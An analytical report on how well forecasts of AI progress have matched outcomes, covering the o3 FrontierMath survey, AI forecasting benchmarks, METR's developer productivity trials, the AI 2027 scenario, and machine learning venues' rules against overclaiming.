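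*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they will give stock phrases too much weight and surprising results too little.

### The survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3

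The best test of how AI forecasters respond to a surprising result happened by accident, when OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 during a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded.

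One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The previous best score was 2%, and OpenAI said o3 had scored just over 25%. Binksmith and colleagues listed the score as 24%, their best guess after allowing for uncertainty about the cost of running the model.

The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 rose from roughly 11% before the o3 announcement to roughly 51% after it. The eventual outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI describes the earlier median as "around 30%" too low and the later one as about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because o3 had already passed the earlier median but had not reached 28%, which is what a forecast 30% lower in relative terms would have been.

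Survey organisers scored 413 of the respondents, of whom 138 had answered before o3 and 275 after, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped create the survey.

The respondents differed from the public, and even from AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and some well-known researchers shared their own forecasts. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. People who follow AI this closely probably heard about o3 within days and understood why the score mattered. A busy official might have responded less, or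 only to the headline.

People who answered before OpenAI's announcement may have differed from those who answered after it, because respondents were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Newsletter readers may have answered early, and followers of the researchers who shared their forecasts may have arrived later. Other news also appeared during those seven weeks. The organisers updated the reference scores on the survey form partway through, so some later respondents may have reacted to the new scores rather than to the announcement.

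The question about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, gives some idea of how much differences between the earlier and later respondents matter. Forecasts submitted after o3 were generally higher, even though the best known score had barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61. Respondents may have reasonably expected o3 to do well on other tasks, or the later group may have been more optimistic from the start. But a difference in optimism could hardly explain a rise of about 40 points in the FrontierMath forecasts.

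The survey doesn't show whether promotional wording affects forecasts, because the announcement included a new number along with any praise. No experiment appears to have tested whether forecasters respond differently to the same score when the announcement is enthusiastic rather than sober.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares the whole group's medians with what happened by the end of 2025. The starting values are the ones Epoch AI lists, with scores after o3's announcement in brackets where they changed.

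| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
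| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right partly by luck. It combines forecasts from an early group, whose median was about 30 points too low, and a later group, twice as large, whose median was about 10 points too high. If everyone had answered after o3, the overall median would have been about 51%, or about 10 points too high.

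The later group was still much closer, and the final rankings also suggest that answering late helped. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who answered before o3, came 41st overall and eighth among the early respondents. Seven early respondents (about 5% of that group) and 33 later ones (about 12%) did better. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third despite submitting forecasts a week before o3. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

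Epoch AI describes the group as mostly right about every benchmark except Cybench, which is a little generous given the OSWorld forecast. Epoch AI's writer called that forecast fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3%, but a later correction raised that score to 72.6%. The forecast was therefore almost 13 points too low, a larger miss than on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the starting values were out of date or open to dispute. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% with an earlier OpenAI model. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts, but the survey accepted only single attempts, and the best eligible score in December was 62%. Some forecasters started from 72%, which may help explain why the median was seven points too high. The medians for the three benchmarks without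 an o3 score were all too low. Five benchmarks are too few to prove a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if generous headline scores had pushed forecasts up.

The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so small differences between forecast and outcome are hard to interpret.

Respondents did worse on revenue, which they underestimated. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a better estimate for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The low starting figure doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the better figure gives only $19.2 billion. But they greatly overestimated how much public concern would rise. Respondents were optimistic about AI, which might have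 led them to overestimate revenue, so general enthusiasm can't explain both errors.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which Epoch AI counts as an underestimate because that rating also rose. However, a single event can't show that 30% was wrong. OpenAI had also replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved.

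Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions in the table was about 77%, close to the intended 80%. That is encouraging, but each question had only one outcome, so a single surprise could make many respondents look overconfident.

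### Whether o3's score was right

Much of the doubt about o3's FrontierMath score concerned OpenAI's role in the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement.

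OpenAI could therefore have trained a model on the answers, although there is no evidence that it did. A high score is also possible without access to the answers. Anthropic had no such access, but its Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the three original levels of difficulty by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. o3 scored about 10%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's explanation for the gap between its result and OpenAI's. Epoch AI said that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the tests covered different sets of problems (180 in one version and 290 in the other). The article also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of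 o3, as saying that the public model was "a different model" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure for o3 that roughly matched Epoch AI's.

OpenAI's score of 25% may therefore have been accurate for the model and settings the company used, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get. Epoch AI later recorded a higher score for o3, 18.7%. There was a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post about o3-mini, quotes Epoch AI as saying it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

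The disputed score still improved the forecasts, reducing their median error from about 30 points to about 10. Even a score of 10% would have been five times the previous record, so forecasters were right to conclude that progress had sped up.

A lower score on the survey form might have led to a better forecast, depending on how people used it. The later group's median forecast was about 27 points above the 24% on the form. Adding 27 points to Epoch AI's two figures for o3 gives 37% and 46%, both closer than the median to the outcome of 40.7%. But the median was also about 2.1 times the score on the form. Multiplying Epoch AI's figures by 2.1 gives 21% and 39%, so someone who started from the lower figure, 10%, would have made a forecast that was far too low.

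A writer at Epoch AI admits overreacting to o3. In May 2025, they expected the best benchmark score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor predictor of whether a model could solve it, since models can sometimes guess an answer with an informal argument.

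The outcome is uncertain too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI released in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. All models scored higher on the corrected version, so the best model of 2025 would probably have scored above 40.7% on it. The later group's forecast of about 51% may therefore have been a better estimate of ability than the official result suggests.

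### Claims that AI can forecast as well as people

Four papers in 2024 claimed or suggested that language models could forecast about as well as people, or better. That September, FutureSearch, which sells AI-powered forecasting, published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which argued that all four were misleading. FutureSearch disclosed that simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete.

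Most of the dispute concerns Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, wrote that a group of 12 models was "not statistically different" from a human crowd. They tested only 31 questions, and nine of the models had no internet access. They also treated scores within 0.081 of each other as equivalent. The human crowd scored 0.19, so answering 50% to every question would also have counted as equivalent to the crowd. The paper clearly overclaims, because a test with such a wide margin can't show that a model forecasts as well as the crowd.

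FutureSearch considered *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, by far the best of the four papers. Its system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. In the abstract, Halawi and colleagues wrote that the system "nears" the crowd, but elsewhere they treated a difference of 0.02 as large. The complaint is about how they framed the result, since readers could find the 0.03 gap in the paper.

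The other two papers had problems with timing. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, by Hsieh and colleagues, compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with AI forecasts made later. The researchers limited searches to earlier dates, but Google's date filter is unreliable, so the AI system may have found information that wasn't available to the human forecasters. This kind of leakage is a common risk when researchers test an AI system on questions whose answers are already public.

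A Twitter thread about *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, by Phan and colleagues, drew more than 500,000 views within two days. On 177 past questions, their system scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd only after the researchers made a statistical adjustment that lowered its score to 0.0934, and they didn't adjust the crowd's score in the same way. Critics also found signs that information about the outcomes had leaked to the system, and Halawi reported that the result didn't hold on another set of questions.

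FutureSearch withdrew a claim about how Phan and colleagues had calculated human performance after readers pointed out that it had misread the paper, and it corrected its description of the internet access in Schoenegger and colleagues' study. One reader thought its definition of "superhuman", consistently beating a good forecasting crowd, was too strict because crowds usually beat most individuals. But its main criticisms rest on figures in the papers, so readers can check them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), who are from outside the company, similarly warn that leakage makes such results hard to trust and that success on a test may not carry over to real forecasting.

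FutureSearch estimated in 2024 that AI systems could beat average or even experienced forecasters but were very unlikely to approach the crowd or the top 2% of individuals on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Systems have improved considerably since then. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that AI had matched the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* was then more cautious.

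ForecastBench is the institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. The systems answer before the outcomes are known, so the answers can't leak. Some questions come from data series such as share prices. Others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often call for judgement about unusual events.

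Forecasts can be "statistically indistinguishable" and still differ in accuracy. For the submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, too high to rule out equal accuracy but far from proof of it. Cassi AI's was 0.41, which is more consistent with equal accuracy. The institute's wording, "likely reached parity", is reasonable for the leading system, but the evidence is weaker for the others.

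A more serious weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the newer systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. Hatch argues in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that claims of superiority will remain hypotheses until both sides answer the same questions at the same time. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Metaculus has run four quarterly comparisons on shared questions, and its professional forecasters beat the best AI systems each time. However, the last comparison covered the second quarter of 2025, and Hatch points out that the professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters.

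Even the institute's own summaries can omit caveats. In February 2026, it surveyed people on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the institute's blog post with its full report. The post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group and noted that people disagreed about the importance of the milestone. It left out the reasons for the disagreement, including that the human score dated from 2024 and that AI systems got many attempts. One respondent said that with enough attempts, some system would eventually pass by chance.

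Those doubts are a reason to discount a narrow win, but not to assume that AI forecasters are still as weak as they were in 2024. Shortly after the February survey, Good Judgment could still cite a large human lead on market questions, but by July the leaderboard no longer showed that lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old baseline.

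## Whether forecasts of AI progress have been too high or too low

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and mathematical problems, sometimes badly. But in early 2025, experts expected AI tools to save experienced programmers a good deal of time, and the tools slowed them down instead. These records are weaker evidence than they seem about whether hype inflates forecasts, because a forecast can be too low and still be higher than it would have been without hype.

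### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, and others were experts in fields such as AI and climate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

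| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An outcome with a probability of 9.3% still happens now and then, so one such result would prove little, but four together are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But a single burst of progress could have produced all four, in which case the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.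 The actual chance is somewhere between these extremes, and even the higher figures are evidence against both groups' forecasts.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so an expert's enthusiasm alone is not a reliable guide.

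The tournament ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It therefore shows that people underestimated AI before the current wave of publicity, but it can't show how that publicity changed their forecasts.

### Millennium Prize Problems and company statements

In June 2025 the institute began a more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, including highly cited computer scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

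The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports answers from August and September 2025, gives medians for the earlier deadlines of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. It also compares the reasons high and low forecasters gave. Many high forecasters cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. They treated his statement as strong, concrete evidence. Low forecasters mostly didn't mention it or dismissed what companies said. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

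Hassabis was much closer to the truth. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 20 months after his statement, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Hassabis had the wrong company and was slightly early, but press reports after his statement had identified Navier–Stokes as the problem DeepMind was working on. On this question, forecasters who dismissed the statement as mere company talk ignored good evidence. One success doesn't make such statements reliable in general, and a forecaster who believed every company's statements would do badly.

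In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel and a co-author of the LEAP paper, described weighing the statement. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and compared the job to being a "bullshit filter". The statement became the biggest influence on Mayland's forecasts of 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, both well above the medians.

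For 2027, however, Mayland gave only 2%. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires at least two years to pass after publication, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026, was recognized as solved seven years after the solution was published.

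Under this rule, OpenAI's proof can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The experts' 10% forecast will then count as too high, although AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The rule also makes it hard to infer distrust from a low forecast for 2030, because some low forecasters thought the waiting period nearly ruled out that date whatever AI achieved. Others read "substantially help" strictly, or pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Mayland added that some panellists may never have seen Hassabis's statement.

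A stricter question on Metaculus (2024) is when an AI system will solve one of the problems independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median answer was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters generally believed, but it suggests doubts persisted until shortly before the proofs appeared.

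### Forecasts that AI overtook early

AI exceeded some LEAP forecasts for 2030 within months. The median expert in the first survey expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, up from 19% at the time. Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% by June 2026. Corrections to faulty problems may explain some of the gain, but the forecast was clearly too low.

A coding test produced a similar surprise. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks, because the set had only 15 problems and 33% means five correct answers. Earlier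 models had solved only one problem each but, as a reader pointed out, three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave about nine months apart. In spring 2026, the panel expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than it had expected earlier. Panelists rated the effect on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals changed their answers little. Across the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

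Respondents to the same survey forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a new measurement put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the other two.

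Longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all now give earlier dates for AGI than before. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence. It does so only partly, since the people who answer surveys, trade in markets and choose a model's assumptions all read the same announcements. The revisions show only that forecasters now think their previous dates were too late, and nobody can yet check whether the new dates are more accurate.

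### Coding tools that slowed programmers down

Forecasts have most clearly been too high about the practical value of AI tools, rather than their test scores. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

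The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Among experts who had read a detailed description of the trial, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a job that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, compared with the 37 minutes implied by the machine learning experts' forecast. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole error.

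Hype may have contributed to these forecasts, but the experts also had experimental evidence for a speedup. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster on artificial tasks. The experts' forecasts fall about halfway between those figures. Someone who relied only on published experiments could have made the same mistake, because the earlier tasks were easier for AI than work on a mature project with strict standards.

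After the trial, the programmers still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Direct experience had barely corrected their expectations, so more careful wording in papers might not have done much either.

The result applied to particular people and tools, and soon began to look out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten who had returned from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two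 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The original forecast of a 24% reduction was badly wrong in early 2025, but may have been about right for the returning programmers by the end of the year.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people can use AI to do many quick jobs that don't matter much, such as building a dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR (2026) examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about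 the first trial. If so, a well-publicised measurement can make people more cautious about their own impressions.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far more capable than any person, within the year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.

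The scenario's largest miss on a benchmark was on SWE-benchVerified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Its revenue prediction of $18 billion was too low, as OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion. Forecasts in the AI Digest survey were also too high in some cases and too low in others.

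The 65% is an average across categories, which the graders used because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead would give 75%, and their median is 84%. In August 2026, AI Futures Project (2026) raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. But it had also removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI had been catching up with the scenario. In the new grading, the scenario's biggest error was about how much attention the public would give AI. China also had not combined its AI projects as the scenario describes.

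Some of the shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The project explained to a reader that its estimate was too high because METR's first trial had not yet appeared. A scenario also does not always match its authors' central forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for an AI that programs better than the best people, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. *AI 2027* has therefore overshot so far, but this reflects less badly on Lifland's own forecasting than the 65% would suggest.

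The project's newer forecasts partly rely on surveys of staff at Anthropic, who have an obvious opportunity to exaggerate. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI rose from 0.25 to 3, a 12-fold increase, or one doubling about every two months. If staff exaggerated the gain by the same factor both times, this growth rate would still be correct. If they were accurate at first and later reported twice the true gain, the real increase would be sixfold, or one doubling every 2.7 months, which is still rapid. The project adjusts for an unusually strong model at the end of the period and for other researchers' doubts, and one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a doubling time of five months.

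### How a vote share became a probability

The wording of a forecast can be misleading. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match this scenario.

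The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, so experts were forecasting the result of a vote. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, but see no chance that "rapid" will win. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. This expert would also answer 23%, and in this case 23% is the probability that "rapid" will win. If experts gave the share they expected on average, an answer of 23% is compatible with anything from no chance to a 46% chance that most panellists will choose "rapid".

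Readers objected, and by early December 2025 the institute had changed the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the researchers had defended the first version, arguing that a panel's later judgement is a reasonable way to settle a vague question. That is a fair reason to ask experts about votes, but their answers are still estimates of vote share rather than probabilities that the scenario will happen.

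The scenario labels also caused problems. The paper's summary describes slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", but in the slow scenario AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Some respondents thought AI had already reached that level, while critics thought it was far too advanced to be the slowest option. Respondents who expected less progress could only choose "slow" as the nearest match.

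Such choices can change estimates greatly. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition of AGI differently can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Reported expert forecasts may therefore depend as much on the questionnaire as on what the experts have read about AI.

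### Three explanations for the errors

If hype inflates forecasts because people take bold claims at face value, forecasts should be too high, especially among people who trust AI companies most. The forecasts for METR's first trial and *AI 2027*'s prediction for SWE-bench fit this pattern. The tournament and the LEAP results don't, and on the Millennium question the forecasters who trusted a company came closer to the truth. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

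Hype might instead make people distrustful, so that they discount true claims along with false ones. Forecasts would then be too low, mainly among people who dismiss what companies say. People who gave low forecasts on the Millennium question fit this description, though they also had reasons unrelated to trust, including the Clay institute's two-year rule. Bowman warned of a similar reaction among researchers who underclaim. But participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI before ChatGPT, when there was less hype to distrust.

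A third possibility is that forecasters mostly extend past trends and pay little attention to wording. If so, their forecasts should be too low when progress speeds up and too high when it slows down. This explanation can account for the most cases, including the low forecasts on FrontierMath and revenue, the high ones for SWE-bench, and even the METR trial, if experts extended the results of earlier experiments to harder work. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any error looks like a change in trend after the fact.

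In the tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, and even their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it, so whatever else they considered apparently didn't help. However, many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

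Extending trends is probably the main cause when forecasters have a series of numbers to work from, but company statements seem to matter more when they don't. For example, forecasters cannot draw a trend from one solved Millennium problem, and Mayland, who had also looked at benchmarks, gave Hassabis's statement the most weight.

These records compare forecasts with outcomes, so they cannot show how much hype changed a forecast. That would require knowing what the same people would have predicted without the hype. Suppose experts would have given an event a 10% chance, publicity raised their estimate to 20%, and the event then happened. Their forecast was too low, even though hype had raised it and made it more accurate. Similarly, hype may not be the reason a forecast was too high, since experts who ignored all publicity might still have predicted a speedup in METR's trial.

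The timing of the answers also makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they may have been. A forecast for 2030 or 2040 can prove too low at any time, if AI reaches the predicted level early, but it can't prove too high until the deadline. By late 2026, LEAP's long-range forecasts could therefore only have proved too low. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year AI would win Olympiad gold, so only a win could settle that question early. The scores in the AI Digest survey and the times in METR's trial don't have this bias, and they include errors in both directions.

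LEAP's organisers ask panellists to explain their forecasts, so they may eventually be able to test whether forecasters who distrust company statements are less accurate. Among panellists who knew about the same statement and read the question in the same way, they could compare those who dismissed the statement with those who didn't. They would need to do this over many questions, because a single statement that came nearly true is too little evidence.

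## Rules that venues set for claims

The main machine learning venues all tell reviewers to check whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, but none limits promotional words. Volunteers do the checking, and the venues seldom penalise an overclaim that gets through. They are much stricter about rules that an organiser can check quickly, such as a requirement to fill in a form. Experience in medicine suggests that publishing a rule for abstracts achieves little unless editors also enforce it.

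### What the main venues require

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist that authors must complete and attach to every submission. The first question in the current version is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Claims should match how far the results can be expected to generalise, and the abstract and introduction should state important limitations. Authors may mention larger goals if they make clear that the paper doesn't reach them.

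The spun abstract about the near-duplicate filter would break this rule because its closing claim is about text classifiers in general. The promotional abstract would probably pass, since the question is about what authors claim rather than how many adjectives they use.

Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. That leniency makes sense for a question about releasing code, which a company may forbid, but less so for the first question, where "no" would mean admitting that the abstract misdescribes the paper. An author who noticed the problem could fix the abstract, and one who didn't would answer "yes". The question may therefore prompt some corrections before submission, but readers can learn almost nothing from the answer.

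In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) also asks reviewers to consider support for claims when they score a paper's quality. Reviewers should expect papers about a practical application to include comparisons with common methods that don't use machine learning. Many of the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found in research on fluid equations would break this rule, but a reviewer would need to know the conventional methods to notice.

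The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) lists two tests for papers in its *Acceptance Criteria*. The more important is whether the claims match the evidence, and the other is whether some readers would be interested in the findings. Authors who claim too much can run more experiments or reduce their claims. The team behind the filter could keep its three benchmarks and write "raised accuracy on two of three English benchmarks".

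TMLR tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't set a record, and it deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". Authors therefore don't have to present their work as a breakthrough to get it published, which removes one of the main reasons for hype. By contrast, NeurIPS reserves its highest overall score for papers with "groundbreaking impact". TMLR does give some papers labels such as "Outstanding", so its authors can still gain from impressing people.

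The journal format also helps. Lipton and Steinhardt worried that conference reviewers can't make authors fix inflated claims, and current NeurIPS rules support this concern. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors can reply to reviews but can't submit a revised paper before the decision, so reviewers have to trust them to make promised changes. The final abstract also can't differ substantially from the submitted one. This stops authors from adding new claims, but it could discourage them from rewriting an abstract that badly overstates the results.

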